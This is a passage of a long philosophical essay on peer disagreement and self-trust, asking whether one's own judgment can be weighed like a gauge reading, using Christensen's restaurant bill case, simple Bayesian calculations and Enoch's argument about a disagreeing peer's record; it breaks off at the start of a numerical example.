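# Self-trust in disagreement and whether you can treat your own judgment as an instrument

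## What would it mean to treat your own judgment as an instrument?

The epistemology of disagreement studies how people should respond when someone who seems equally well placed to judge reaches a different answer. Such disagreements are common. In their introduction to the collection *Disagreement*, Feldman and Warfield (2010) mention two weather forecasters who disagree about the weekend, two economists who disagree about interest rates, and two chess players of equal rank who disagree about whether White has the better position. Each person can see that the other is equally capable.

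Much of the debate concerns self-trust, which means relying on your own faculties and judgment in forming beliefs and having a positive attitude to that reliance. Anyone who holds an opinion trusts their own judgment to some degree. When an equally able person disagrees, it becomes unclear whether you should trust your judgment more than theirs. On the instrument view, you should not. Your judgment is a source of information with a certain success rate, and you should treat it as you would a reading from a gauge whose reliability you know.

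### The restaurant case

Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) introduced an example that philosophers still use, in which five people divide a restaurant bill and two of them get different answers. A later version, in Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), has only two diners. You and a friend agree to add a 20% tip, split the total evenly and round up to the next dollar. You both do the sum in your heads, as you have many times before. When your answers differed in the past, a calculator showed that the two of you were right equally often, and you have no reason to think either of you is sharper than the other tonight. You get $43 and your friend gets $45.

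Christensen does not give the amount of the bill. Marušić and White (2023), in *Disagreement and alienation*, suppose it is $71 and write out the steps. A tenth of $71 is $7.10, so the tip is $14.20 and the total is $85.20. Half of that is $42.60, which rounds up to $43.

So your answer is correct, and the figures in front of you prove it. Christensen still thinks you should now be roughly as confident in $45 as in $43, and he says even opponents of his general position typically concede something close to this. The puzzle is why you should be, and whether the same explanation applies to harder questions.

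A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A prior is the credence you hold before you take a given piece of evidence into account, so you have different priors relative to different pieces of evidence. Suppose you do the sum and have a credence of 0.9 that your share is $43. That is your prior for $43 relative to your friend's announcement. Your prior relative to your own arithmetic is much lower, because a glance at the bill would give you only a rough idea of your share.

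The bill and the agreed tip are first-order evidence, which is evidence about the question itself. Your friend's answer is higher-order evidence, which bears on how well you have judged the first-order evidence. News that you were exhausted would work similarly. Schoenfield's *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (2015) describes a pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii and then hears from ground control that the plane's altitude carries a high risk of hypoxia, which impairs reasoning. The fuel gauge reading is first-order evidence and the radio message is higher-order evidence. The message doesn't change how much fuel is in the tank, yet many people think it should make the pilot less confident that there is enough.

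Your friend is your epistemic peer on restaurant arithmetic, meaning that before the disagreement you expect them to be as well informed and as reliable on the question as you are. Feldman and Warfield describe a stricter sense, in which peers share all their evidence and are exactly equal in the relevant abilities, but they concede that real people rarely, if ever, meet this standard. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, requires only that you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about the question. The diners' history with the calculator is evidence that they are peers in this sense.

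Conciliationism is the view that you should move substantially towards a peer's opinion when the two of you disagree. The Equal Weight View is the form of conciliationism on which your opinion and a peer's count equally. Opponents of conciliationism hold some version of the steadfast view, on which it can be rational to keep your opinion, or most of your confidence in it, when a peer disagrees. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, arranges these positions on a spectrum, from the view that you should give a peer's opinion equal weight to the view that you may sometimes give it none. Conciliationism was prominent early in the debate, but according to *More hope for conciliationism* (2025), most of the attention it has received since has been negative.

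Conciliationists need a reason why you may not simply say, "My friend thinks the share is $45. But it is $43, as I have just worked out, so my friend has made a mistake and I can ignore the answer." Christensen offers a principle called Independence, which says that when you assess how far to credit another person's belief about a claim, in order to decide whether to change your own, you should not rely on the reasoning behind your initial belief about that claim. The principle is meant to rule out dismissals that beg the question. Christensen observes that without some such rule, a layperson could dismiss any number of acknowledged experts by noting that they had all reached the wrong conclusion. A large part of the dispute over dogmatism is about whether Independence is defensible.

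Independence still allows you to use your friend's record, how much wine each of you has drunk, how sure each of you felt, and even the fact that an answer strikes you as absurd. Elga discusses a modest dinner at which you calculate that each person owes $28 and your friend calculates $280. Before doing any arithmetic, you would have expected that if your friend reached a figure you found insane, your friend would probably be wrong. You can therefore favour $28 without relying on the calculation that produced it. You lose this reason to favour your answer if your friend finds it equally insane and each of you has been right in some past disputes of this sort.

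### Reading a gauge

Roger White, who is not the White of Marušić and White, asks in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009) whether people should extend to themselves an attitude they routinely take to others. You treat someone as a thermometer, in this sense, when you use their beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. If you should treat yourself in a parallel way, then your opinion and your friend's are like two thermometer readings seen by a third party. It would then appear, White says, that you cannot reasonably trust your own convictions over your friend's unless you had some earlier reason to think yourself the more likely to be right. (White goes on to suggest, on probabilistic grounds, that the predicament may not be as bad as it seems.)

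Actual thermometers make equal weight look obvious. In an example from Kelly, your thermometer reads 68 degrees and mine reads 72, and the two have been equally reliable in the past. It would be unreasonable for you to stay with 68 just because that reading came from your thermometer. Kelly accepts this but still rejects the Equal Weight View. In his example, the two readings are all the relevant evidence anyone has, whereas at the restaurant you also have the bill.

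Probability theory gives an exact rule for reading a gauge. Let p be some claim, such as "Horse A won the race", and let the gauge have two possible readings, p and not-p. Let r be its reliability, the probability that it reads correctly, and assume that r is the same whether p is true or false. Let c be your prior for p. Then

P(p given that the gauge reads p) = cr / (cr + (1 − c)(1 − r))

The term cr is the probability that p is true and the gauge reads correctly. The other term in the denominator, (1 − c)(1 − r), is the probability that p is false and the gauge wrongly reads p. The formula therefore gives the share of p readings that are correct. Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (2025) uses it to explain what it would mean to treat the outputs of your own mental processes as the "readouts" of an instrument.

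Pittard (2019), in *Fundamental disagreements and the limits of instrumentalism*, considers a spectator who judges close horse races correctly nine times out of ten, so that r = 0.9. If the spectator has no prior reason to favour either horse, c is 0.5, and on seeming to see Horse A win, the spectator should have a credence of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9 that it did. Now suppose the spectator seems to see an outsider win, a horse with a prior of only 0.2. In 100 such races, the outsider would win about 20, and the spectator would call 18 of those correctly. The other horse would win about 80, and the spectator would wrongly call 8 of those for the outsider. So 18 of the 26 calls for the outsider would be right, and the spectator's credence that the outsider won should be about 0.69.

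With a prior of 0.2, a judge who is right 90% of the time should be only 69% confident. The rule "I am 90% reliable, so I should be 90% confident" is correct only when the prior is one half. Matheson (2020), reviewing Pittard's later book in *Debating the Significance of Disagreement*, reports the complaint that philosophers who compare people with instruments have neglected the prior, even though how much you should trust any instrument depends on both the prior and its reliability. A gauge that does no better than chance has r = 0.5, and the formula then returns the prior, c, unchanged.

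If a second, equally reliable gauge reads not-p, the two readings cancel out and you return to your prior, which need not be one half. This is easiest to see in odds. A reading of p from a gauge with r = 0.9 multiplies the odds on p by 9, and a reading of not-p divides them by 9. From a prior of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, the first reading takes you to 9 to 4, which is the 0.69 found above, and the second takes you back to 1 to 4. The calculation assumes that the gauges are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in the other more or less likely. If both diners had misread a smudged figure on the bill, their answers would not count as two separate readings.

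Cancelling is different from averaging, although writers on disagreement often describe the Equal Weight View as "splitting the difference". Suppose two independent gauges with r = 0.9 both read p and the prior is 0.5. Each reading alone would justify a credence of 0.9, and averaging them would also give 0.9, but together they justify odds of 81 to 1, or a credence of nearly 0.99. Christensen makes a similar point about people. If you have a credence of 0.92 and learn that a peer has independently arrived at 0.91, you should normally become more confident, because the peer's result is evidence that you have not made a mistake.

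The same reasoning applies at the restaurant, although there are more than two possible answers. If a glance at the bill gave you no reason to prefer $43 to $45, the two answers cancel out and you should think the two figures equally likely, with a little credence left for the possibility that you are both wrong. But if you remember paying $43 each for much the same meal last week, you should still lean towards $43 after the disagreement. You should lean the same way if your friend had said $43 and you had said $45, so you aren't favouring your own answer.

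### Three claims about your own judgment

Critics of the instrument view point out that people don't relate to their own minds the way they relate to a device on the wall. Critics tend to combine three different claims in this objection.

Even when you treat your judgment as an instrument, you cannot avoid relying on it. The gauge formula requires values for c and r, which are credences you formed using your own judgment. Marušić and White argue that a person can sometimes reason "I believe that the evidence supports p, and I am fairly reliable, so p is probably true", but nobody could always reason like this. At some stage you have to draw a conclusion from the evidence, and not merely record that you are inclined to draw it.

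A further claim is that your relation to your own judgment differs in kind from your relation to other people's. When you work out that the share is $43, your judgment is your answer to the question, whereas your friend's judgment is a fact about your friend from which you may infer something about the bill. One effect of this difference is that you cannot use your own reaction to the evidence as a check on itself. Christensen notes that if you calculate $43 and then reflect that you have just got $43, the reflection should not make you any more confident, but learning that a reliable friend got $43 should.

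The last claim is that you may give your own judgment more weight than a peer's, without independent evidence that you are more reliable. This is egocentric weighting, and Elga calls the corresponding position the extra weight view. In the formula, it means entering your own reading with a higher r than your record supports. Even a small difference in r can have a large effect. If you start from a prior of 0.5, rate yourself at 0.95 and your friend at 0.9, and then disagree, your credence that you are right is about 0.68, compared with 0.5 if you had rated yourselves equally.

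Having to rely on your own judgment does not by itself justify egocentric weighting. You have to read both of Kelly's thermometers with your own eyes, but this is no reason to favour the one that belongs to you. Matheson makes a related objection to Pittard, who argues that some of our most basic judgments must be justified in a way that does not rest on neutral evidence of our reliability. Matheson agrees, because otherwise we would face a general scepticism. But a peer's disagreement is a defeater, meaning evidence that removes or weakens the support for a belief you already hold. Being entitled to rely on a judgment before anyone has challenged it does not show that you are still entitled to rely on it afterwards.

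The difference in kind between your own opinion and a friend's is also not enough to justify standing firm. Christensen accepts that the two play different evidential roles for you, and still defends conciliationism. Marušić and White put much more emphasis on the difference and reject the Equal Weight View, but they also find standard steadfast views inadequate, at least where people are inquiring together. The difference can even give you a reason to trust your own judgment less. Christensen imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that distorts algebraic reasoning without the subject noticing, with an even chance of having received the active pill. This gives him a reason to distrust his own algebra, but it is irrelevant for anyone else working on the same problem.

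You can also be steadfast without egocentric weighting. On what Elga calls the right-reasons view, the diner who said $43 may keep that answer because the bill supports it, but the diner who said $45 may not keep theirs. Whoever assessed the evidence correctly may stand firm, whether or not that person is you.

Anyone defending egocentric weighting therefore has to argue for it, and the other two claims are the natural place to start. In Feldman and Warfield's summary, Ralph Wedgwood argues that it is rational to have a special, fundamental trust in your own moral intuitions, and impossible to have the same trust in another person's, so both parties to a moral dispute may rationally be more confident in their own view. The step from a special kind of trust to greater confidence needs support. A similar argument about arithmetic would have to explain why you should favour $43 because you calculated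 it, when the calculator has confirmed your friend's answers as often as yours.

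## Can anyone stop relying on their own judgment?

Few philosophers dispute that people have to rely on their own judgment, but philosophers disagree about what follows from this. Much of the recent discussion starts from Richard Foley's *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001). Foley asks how much self-trust is appropriate for someone who wants accurate and comprehensive beliefs.

### Checking your faculties with your faculties

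People often check one faculty by relying on others. If you doubt your mental arithmetic, you can use a calculator, but you then rely on your eyes to read the display and on your memory of what you typed. If you doubt your eyes, you can ask someone else to read the display, but you then rely on your hearing. You cannot check all your faculties at once, because any evidence you collect will reach you through perception or memory, and any argument you build on it will depend on your ability to see whether one step follows from another. You would have to assume that your faculties are reliable in order to show that they are.

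Descartes's defense of his own judgment is notoriously circular. He argued that whatever he perceived clearly and distinctly must be true because God would not let him be deceived, but he relied on clear and distinct perception to prove that God exists. Foley adds that Descartes would not have escaped the circle even if his theology had been impossible to doubt. People might be made so that they cannot doubt certain falsehoods, and Descartes could not appeal to God's goodness to rule this out without begging the question again.

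Foley finds the same flaw in modern attempts to prove that our beliefs are mostly true. Donald Davidson, for example, argued that in the simplest cases we must take a belief to be about whatever causes it, so our beliefs could not be largely mistaken. Foley's objection applies even if this theory is true, because Davidson defends it with intricate philosophical arguments, and anyone who doubts their own ability to reason will also doubt their assessment of those arguments.

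Some philosophers reply that sceptics are in a worse position, since they use reasoning to cast doubt on reasoning. Foley rejects this reply because a sceptic can assume, for the sake of argument, that our methods are reliable, and then try to show that using them rigorously produces evidence against them. The attempt may fail, but it is coherent. So you cannot show that a faculty works just by pointing out that everyone, sceptics included, has to use it.

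Fricker (2014) points out in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others* that an argument for the reliability of your faculties need not be circular in form, because that reliability need not be among its premises. But someone who did not already know whether their reasoning was sound could not find out by going through the argument. Fricker thinks this is indisputable for the faculties that every argument requires: the ability to recognise obvious truths and valid inferences, and the short-term memory that holds the steps together. The case is slightly less clear for perception and longer-term memory, because a proof by pure reasoning that perception is reliable is at least conceivable. But Fricker accepts Foley's view that nobody can independently vindicate these faculties either.

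Inquiry therefore begins with what Foley calls a leap of faith. Fricker defines such a leap as relying on a fact without adequate evidence for it. She imagines someone running from a predator who comes to a ravine with a rickety bridge. They have no evidence that the bridge will hold, but they will certainly die if they stay, so it makes sense to rely on it.

### Why Foley thinks the leap is rational

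For Foley, a belief is rational, in the sense that most interests him, if it would withstand your own deepest criticism on reflection, given that you want your beliefs to be accurate and comprehensive. This standard doesn't require you to prove, without circularity, that you formed the belief reliably. If it did, no belief would be rational. To apply the test, you use your own faculties to build up a picture of the world, including yourself and how you get your information. Then you ask whether anything in that picture gives you grounds to criticise the way you formed your beliefs.

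Passing the test does not guarantee that you are right. A brain in a vat, whose experiences all come from a computer, might pass it and still be wrong about almost everything. Foley accepts this, and holds that such a brain would be very unlucky but its beliefs would still be rational.

Fricker broadly endorses this account but has two worries about it. The first is that it doesn't fully explain why you may use your faculties before you have completed the test. She fills this gap with the principle that "ought" implies "can". Nobody can form beliefs without using their faculties, so it cannot be true that people ought not to use them, and using them is therefore permissible. She notes that this is permission only in a weak sense, because it rests on the lack of an alternative. Her second worry is that Foley is too optimistic about how the test will turn out. He discusses studies in which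 people are prone to certain fallacies of inference, and concludes that people can and must learn to do better. But reflection might instead leave someone with lasting doubts about their own reasoning.

Foley's standard is more demanding than the word "faith" suggests. You can use everything you have learned about yourself, including your past mistakes, in self-criticism. At the restaurant, you know that the calculator has confirmed your friend's answers as often as yours. If you remain sure of $43 and can't explain why that record doesn't matter tonight, your confidence is open to criticism on grounds you accept.

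### Who decides how much you count?

In *Not just a truthometer* (2010), David Enoch argues that we cannot eliminate the first-person perspective from belief formation. "Truthometer" is Enoch's name for a device with a certain probability of tracking the truth, and on the instrument view you are one such device among others. Enoch replies that even if you decide to treat yourself that way, it will be "the full, not merely the one-truthometer-among-many, you" who decides (quoted in Peter 2018, *Epistemic Self-Trust and Doxastic Disagreements*).

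You cannot stop relying on your own judgment by adopting a better rule, because this leads to a regress. Suppose five people split the bill, and you resolve to count yourself as one truthometer out of five and accept the majority's answer. You and one other person got $43, and the other three got $45. To apply your rule, you have to judge that a majority is a good guide here, that the five of you are about equally reliable, that nobody copied anyone else, and that three people did say $45. If you worry that you sometimes misapply such rules, you could adopt a further rule to lower your confidence in the majority's answer according to how often you do. But then you have to estimate how often that happens and apply the further rule correctly. However many rules you add, you will have to apply the last one using judgment that you have not weighed.

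The regress limits how much of your judgment you can weigh at one time, but you can still weigh any particular judgment. In the example, you rely on your own judgment throughout, yet end up believing $45 rather than the total you calculated. You based that belief on your judgment about the five diners, and you gave your own arithmetic no more weight than anyone else's.

Fricker holds that you should give up a firm opinion and adopt another person's when you have good empirical grounds to believe that the other person is more expert on the question. You rely on your own judgment to identify the expert, but your original opinion may end up with no weight. So being unable to eliminate your own perspective is compatible with both equal weight and complete deference.

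Enoch wants a stronger conclusion, and Lee reconstructs Enoch's argument for it in *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide*. You form your beliefs about other people's reliability from your own perspective too, so much of your evidence about a friend's reliability is how often your friend has seemed right to you. Even when a calculator settles the matter, you have to read the calculator. Enoch infers that a new disagreement is normally a reason to rate your friend's reliability lower. That inference needs a premise about what disagreements are evidence of, which the regress does not supply.

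### Trust that you can have only in yourself

Wedgwood's case for a fundamental trust in your own moral intuitions depends on how you form beliefs. A moral intuition is the experience of a moral verdict striking you as true without your having reasoned your way to it. According to Wedgwood, you may base a moral belief directly on your current intuition, even if you have no independent reason to think your intuitions are reliable. You cannot do this with someone else's intuition, because you first have to learn that they have it and then decide what to infer from that.

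*Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*, a detailed reply in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, points out that Wedgwood's argument depends on the difference between having an intuition and having evidence that one exists, and not strictly on whose intuition it is. If you could somehow base a belief directly on my intuition, you would be permitted to do so under Wedgwood's argument. Your own past and future intuitions are in the same position as mine, since at present you can only know about them rather than have them.

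The paper uses an example to argue that this is the wrong place to draw the line. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's Loop Case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you can turn it onto a side track that loops back towards them. If you turn it, the five will survive only because the trolley hits a person on the side track and stops. Suppose you consider the case carefully and it strikes you that turning the trolley is permissible. You go out for a cigarette and stop thinking about it. When you come back and read the description with equal care, it strikes you that turning the trolley is wrong. You remember your earlier reaction and have no reason to think either is more reliable. It seems you should suspend judgment, but Wedgwood's argument appears to let you side with whichever intuition you are having now.

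A defender of Wedgwood could say that the switch is evidence of unreliability, since at most one of your two reactions can be right. But at most one person can be right when two people disagree, so this defence would also require suspending judgment in disputes where Wedgwood wants to allow people to stand firm. Alternatively, the two reactions might discredit the method that produced them. In that case you should also begin to doubt your verdicts on other trolley problems. According to the paper, this is implausible, since your doubt should be about the Loop Case.

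Wedgwood has an example that seems to favour his side. Suppose you learn that you will one day find it admirably tough-minded for the police to torture people suspected of serious crimes. You would surely conclude that your moral sense was going to deteriorate, and you wouldn't move towards the future opinion. *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* agrees with this verdict but explains it differently. One of your two selves must be badly mistaken. You know enough about your present state to rule out many of the obvious sources of error, but you have no idea what will have happened to your future self. This is independent evidence that your future self is the mistaken one. You have no such evidence in the Loop Case, because you know that you only smoked a cigarette between the two reactions.

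The Loop Case has a parallel in arithmetic. If you add up the bill twice with equal care, and get $43 the first time and $45 the second, you should add it up again rather than prefer $45 just because it is your current answer. Being able to base a belief directly on your present thinking does not make that thinking more likely to be correct than your thinking five minutes ago, so it is hard to see why it would make your thinking more likely to be correct than your friend's.

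### Coming first and counting for more

In her general diagnosis of these arguments, Peter accepts that self-trust is basic, in the sense that you need it before you can trust anyone else. You use your own faculties to take another person's opinion into account, so your trust in other people derives from your trust in yourself. This describes how people come to have their beliefs. The claim that you should trust your own faculties more than other people's is a further claim, about what is rational. Someone can accept the description and reject the further claim, as Peter says Foley and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski do.

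Peter, like Fricker, uses the principle that "ought" implies "can" to work out what the basic role of self-trust does justify. If you were permitted to use your faculties only when you had evidence of their reliability, you could form hardly any beliefs, so you must be permitted to use them without such evidence. But permission to rely on a faculty is not a reason to believe it is reliable. You may use your memory and still suspend judgment about how good it is. Similarly, the person running from the predator in Fricker's example is right to step onto the bridge, but would be wrong to conclude that it must be sound.

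Using your arithmetic doesn't by itself give you grounds to believe it is reliable. Suppose you work out that the share is $43, notice that you believe it is $43, and record one success for your arithmetic. After a hundred sums, you have a perfect record, but you would have one even if half your answers were wrong, because you checked each answer against itself.

Egocentric weighting requires a reason to think you are more reliable than your friend, and being permitted to rely on yourself doesn't give you one. If nothing else favours your $43 or your friend's $45, two equally reliable and independent answers cancel out, as two gauge readings do, whether r is 0.6 or 0.99. You don't need to know how reliable you are, as long as you have reason to think your friend is equally reliable. To favour $43, you would need a higher r than your friend, and the fact that you can't help using your own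 faculties is not evidence of how accurate they are.

Outside restaurants, people often have no such record. Machuca (2024) argues that in real disputes we have limited or inaccurate information about both our own standing and that of the people who disagree with us, so self-trust can rarely break the symmetry in favour of our own views. He favours suspending judgment.

One could resist Peter by denying that the permission is so weak. Some philosophers hold that everyone is entitled, before gathering any evidence, to believe that their perceptual faculties are reliable, and one could say the same about moral intuition or reasoning in general. Even if this is right, your friend would have a similar entitlement, and it would still be unclear why you should assume less about your friend's faculties than about your own. *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* argues that, on this view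 of intuition, you can avoid extending the entitlement to other people only by claiming that an intuition has special significance for you merely because it is yours.

Peter holds that self-trust is a practical stance, which you may take unless you have evidence that you have trusted yourself too much.

### From trust in yourself to trust in others

Foley and Zagzebski think that trusting yourself gives you reason to trust other people. In Fricker's account of Foley's argument, you learn by using your own faculties that you got most of your concepts and many of your beliefs from parents, teachers and others around you, who got theirs in much the same way. You also learn that human beings have broadly similar intellectual equipment. So if you trust your own faculties without proof, you risk inconsistency by refusing to trust other people, whose faculties and beliefs have the same origins as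 yours. Foley concludes that someone's belief in a claim is a reason for you to accept it, even if you know nothing else about them, as long as you have no evidence against the claim or their competence.

Zagzebski's version rests on the principle that you should treat like cases alike. You trust yourself in general, and you discover that other normal, mature humans have the same natural desire for truth and the same general powers as you. So consistency requires you to trust them in general too. She writes, "The default position is trust, not distrust."

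Fricker thinks this argument fails, though she finds it tempting. She separates two ways of reading it. On the first, you start from the belief that you are reliable. If you know which of your features explain your reliability, you can infer that other people with those features are probably reliable too. Fricker accepts this inference but denies that it leads to trust in people generally. The abilities all humans share make people reliable about dull matters, such as whether there is a table in front of them. On questions where you might want someone else's opinion, such as what happened at an important meeting or which laptop is the best value, reliability depends on training, experience and carefulness, which vary from person to person. A shared upbringing would at most give you reason to trust people who went to your school. You also often have good grounds to trust someone without comparing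 them with yourself. For example, you can know that your doctor trained at an excellent medical school even if you have no medical ability.

The argument might instead start from the bare fact that you rely on yourself, whatever you believe about your reliability. Fricker responds by returning to the bridge example. Someone who crosses a rotten bridge to escape a predator can consistently refuse to cross similar bridges when nothing is chasing them. Similarly, you rely on your own faculties because you have no choice, but you do have a choice about relying on other people's. Fricker adds that treating like cases alike matters only when you owe something to those you are treating. A teacher who punishes one pupil for stealing from the stationery cupboard must punish the others who did the same, but you may accept a chocolate today and refuse one tomorrow without giving anyone grounds for complaint.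 Even if you owe other people respect, Fricker argues, respect for a person is not evidence that what they believe is true, so it is not a reason to believe it.

The objection is strong against a policy of trusting strangers by default, but much weaker when a peer disagrees with you. Fricker says that believing other people are as reliable as you are does not force you to trust them as much as yourself, because only self-trust is inescapable. You may be unable to stop trusting your faculties as a whole, but you can stop trusting your answer to a particular sum. If you get $43 and an equally reliable friend gets $45, nothing compels you to go on believing $43, since you can leave the question open and use a calculator.

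*Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* makes the opposite criticism of Foley, that he asks for too little trust in other people. Foley bases trust in others on evidence that they resemble you. A disagreement is some evidence that they do not, so his argument is weakest where people disagree, and the paper concludes that it supports a broadly steadfast position. For moral questions, the paper defends a stronger principle, on which another person's intuition gives you as much initial reason to believe a claim as your own would, whether or not you have evidence that the two of you are similar. It draws on Derek Parfit's thought experiment in which surgeons transplant the two halves of a person's brain into two different bodies, and each of the resulting people seems to remember the original person's life. Parfit used such cases to argue that identity is not what matters in survival.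 The paper argues that identity also isn't significant enough to justify trusting your own past and future intuitions by default but not other people's.

Fricker's reasoning suggests a reply. The relevant difference between you and other people may simply be that you cannot avoid using your own faculties, and have nothing to do with identity. But you can avoid relying on an intuition you had before a cigarette break, and in the Loop Case it still seems wrong to ignore it. Inescapability therefore cannot fully explain why your past intuitions count, unless they count only because you have evidence of their reliability. How much trust you owe a stranger with no record remains an open question, but the diners don't need to answer it because they have years of records.

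### Is self-trust more than reliance?

The arguments from circularity and regress concern self-trust in the thin sense of relying on your faculties. *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* deliberately uses this sense, and Fricker treats reliance as the core of self-trust. According to Fricker, Zagzebski adds an absence of doubt and a feeling of confidence. Peter adds a positive attitude towards this reliance, which need not include believing that you are reliable.

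Some philosophers want a richer account of self-trust, on which you trust yourself as a person and not only your eyes and memory. You can decide to look something up or have your eyes tested, which your memory and eyesight cannot do. You can also expect yourself to do these things, and reproach yourself if you don't. Foley's own standard seems to need a person too, since a faculty cannot criticise itself on reflection. On the richer account, trusting yourself is much like trusting a friend to take care over something that matters to you.

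Nobody can stop relying on perception, memory and reasoning altogether and still have beliefs, but people do lose trust in themselves in the richer sense. A student who has mastered a subject may still doubt that anything they think about it is worth saying, even though their memory and reasoning work as well as ever. Since people can lack this kind of self-trust, its defenders cannot justify it as unavoidable and have to show that people who have it think better. It also gives you no particular reason to insist on $43 when a reliable friend gets a different answer, because trusting yourself to be careful includes trusting yourself to add up the bill again.

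## Does a disagreement show that the other person is less reliable?

Having to rely on your own judgment doesn't give you a reason to favour it over a peer's, but Enoch thinks the disagreement itself does. He argues that when a peer disagrees with you, this is evidence that they are less reliable than you thought. You would then need no earlier reason to rate yourself higher.

### The argument from the other person's record

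Lee explains the argument with a disagreement about a chocolate mousse. Suppose you taste the mousse and conclude that the café made it from a chocolate called Guanaja. Your friend Solomon tastes it and thinks the chocolate is Caraïbe. From past conversations, each of you regards the other as equally well informed and reliable about chocolate.

You have to assess Solomon with your own palate and knowledge of chocolate, so a significant part of your evidence about him is his record as you see it. You think the chocolate in the mousse is Guanaja, so in your view Solomon has just added a mistake to that record, and mistakes are evidence of unreliability. Enoch concludes that you should now trust Solomon's judgment of chocolate less than your own, unless you have some special reason to doubt yourself, such as being drunk when he is sober.

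Foley had already made a similar argument. He gives other people's opinions some initial credibility, but in a passage Christensen quotes, he holds that a conflict of opinion removes it "because, by my lights, the person has become unreliable". He adds that you may still have reason to defer to someone better placed to judge. Foley is discussing people whose training and past accuracy you know nothing about, while Enoch applies the reasoning to someone you already consider your equal.

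Enoch thinks your reason for trusting Solomon less should be "Solomon believes it isn't Guanaja, whereas it is," rather than "Solomon believes it isn't Guanaja, whereas I believe it is." He concedes that a difference of belief alone would count equally against both of you. A teacher marking a test reasons the same way. If a pupil writes that 7 × 8 is 54, the teacher marks the answer wrong because 7 × 8 is 56, not because the teacher believes it is 56. So Enoch isn't claiming that your opinion deserves extra weight because it is yours.

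This reasoning begs the question against Solomon, because the point you disagree about is whether the chocolate is Guanaja. According to Lee, Enoch replies that begging the question this way is harmless and that people have to do it to avoid radical scepticism. That may be a good reply to a sceptic who challenges all your beliefs at once, but Solomon is challenging only your verdict on a mousse, which you can set aside without giving up any other belief.

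The argument does not give you permission to ignore Solomon. Peter reads Enoch as holding that the disagreement is a reason to rate your peer lower, and not a reason to become less confident in your own belief. Enoch's summary of *Not just a truthometer* is more guarded. In his subtitle he recommends taking yourself seriously, "but not too seriously", and he finds none of the existing answers to the problem plausible. He offers no general rule for how much confidence you should lose. He thinks the answer depends on whether your background credences, including your conditional ones, are justified, and that philosophers can therefore offer little positive theory that covers every peer disagreement.

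A conditional credence is how likely you think one thing is, supposing that another is true. The relevant one here is your credence, before the disagreement, that the chocolate was Guanaja, supposing that you judged that it was and Solomon judged that it wasn't. If that credence should have been 0.5, you should now be undecided, but if it should have been 0.9, you can stay fairly confident. Enoch's argument therefore doesn't settle how far a particular disagreement should move you.

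The premise about records is also more plausible in some subjects than in others. At the restaurant, a calculator showed how often your friend was right. You relied on your eyesight to read it, but not on the mental arithmetic now in dispute. But if you have only ever judged Solomon by your own palate, his record is largely a record of how often he agreed with you. Lee points out that when you score people this way, you gain evidence that Solomon is as reliable as you are each time he seems right to you, and evidence that he is less reliable each time he seems wrong, so nothing he said about chocolate could show you that he was the better judge.

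### The other person can argue in the same way

Christensen accepts part of this argument. In a passage that Lee quotes, he agrees that if your friend's conclusion seems wrong to you, that is evidence that your friend has made a mistake. But he adds that the friend's disagreement "also constitutes evidence that I have made a mistake". In his example, you and a former classmate are meteorologists who have studied the same data, know the same models and have forecast equally well in the past. You put the chance of rain tomorrow at 55%, and your classmate puts it at 45%. Christensen thinks you should revise your forecast, because your classmate is as likely as you are to have read the data correctly. He thinks this even though you could argue that the data support 55% and your classmate must therefore have misjudged them this time.

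Gurpreet Rattan, another philosopher whose objection Lee discusses, focuses on the reasoning each person can use. If you may demote Solomon because he is wrong about the mousse, then he may demote you because he thinks you are wrong about it. Once you take this into account, it is hard to see why your argument should give you more reason to trust yourself than his gives him.

Enoch replies that the objection misdescribes your reason. You are appealing to the fact that the chocolate is Guanaja, and from your point of view only Solomon has got that wrong. If you were appealing to the fact that your beliefs differ, you would have to treat yourself and Solomon alike. You can admit that you might be mistaken, and that Solomon would argue in the same way, without admitting that his argument is as good as yours, because one of the two arguments has a false premise and, as far as you can tell, it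 is his.

Lee thinks this reply fails because Christensen and Rattan had already described each party as thinking the other wrong, not just as having a different opinion. Lee adds that you can recognise, from your own point of view, that Solomon thinks you are wrong. For example, you try to persuade Solomon that the chocolate is Guanaja, which makes sense only if you realise that he thinks it isn't. Because you had judged the two of you equally reliable, you have no more reason to explain the dispute by his unreliability than by yours.

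This answer depends on you and Solomon having equal records. Someone who had never tasted dark chocolate could also tell you, "You think it's Guanaja, but it isn't, so you must be unreliable." They would be arguing in the same way as you, but that needn't worry you. The similarity between Solomon's argument and yours matters because you have good reason to think he is right as often as you are.

Lee also considers a defence that Enoch could base on the difference between taking part in a dispute and watching one. An onlooker who hasn't tasted the mousse has only two conflicting reports, and no reason to blame one of you more than the other. You have tasted it, so your evidence might make it rational for you to demote Solomon, even though it would be irrational for the onlooker to do so.

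Lee responds that the taste of the mousse is only part of your evidence. You also know that your palate is fallible, and that Solomon's has been no worse. Peter makes much the same point with a hiring panel. You rank a candidate last, and a colleague whom you generally consider your peer ranks them first. You now have reason to think that at least one of you has misjudged the applications, but you can't tell from the disagreement alone which of you it was.

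Solomon is protected from demotion because he makes mistakes no more often than you do. Your fallibility alone would not protect him, since a person who is right 99 times in 100 is fallible but can still reasonably blame most disagreements on someone who is right only 60 times in 100. Lee allows that the argument might still work for someone who was unaware of being fallible and didn't realise that their peer thought them wrong, but there can't be many such people.

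### What one disagreement does to both estimates

An example with made-up numbers shows where the asymmetry in Enoch's argument comes from. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, p and not-p. You and a peer each have a reliability of either 0.9 or 0.6, with equal probability, so you expect each of you to have a reliability of 0.75. Your errors are independent, and nothing else favours either answer. You conclude p, and your peer concludes not-p.

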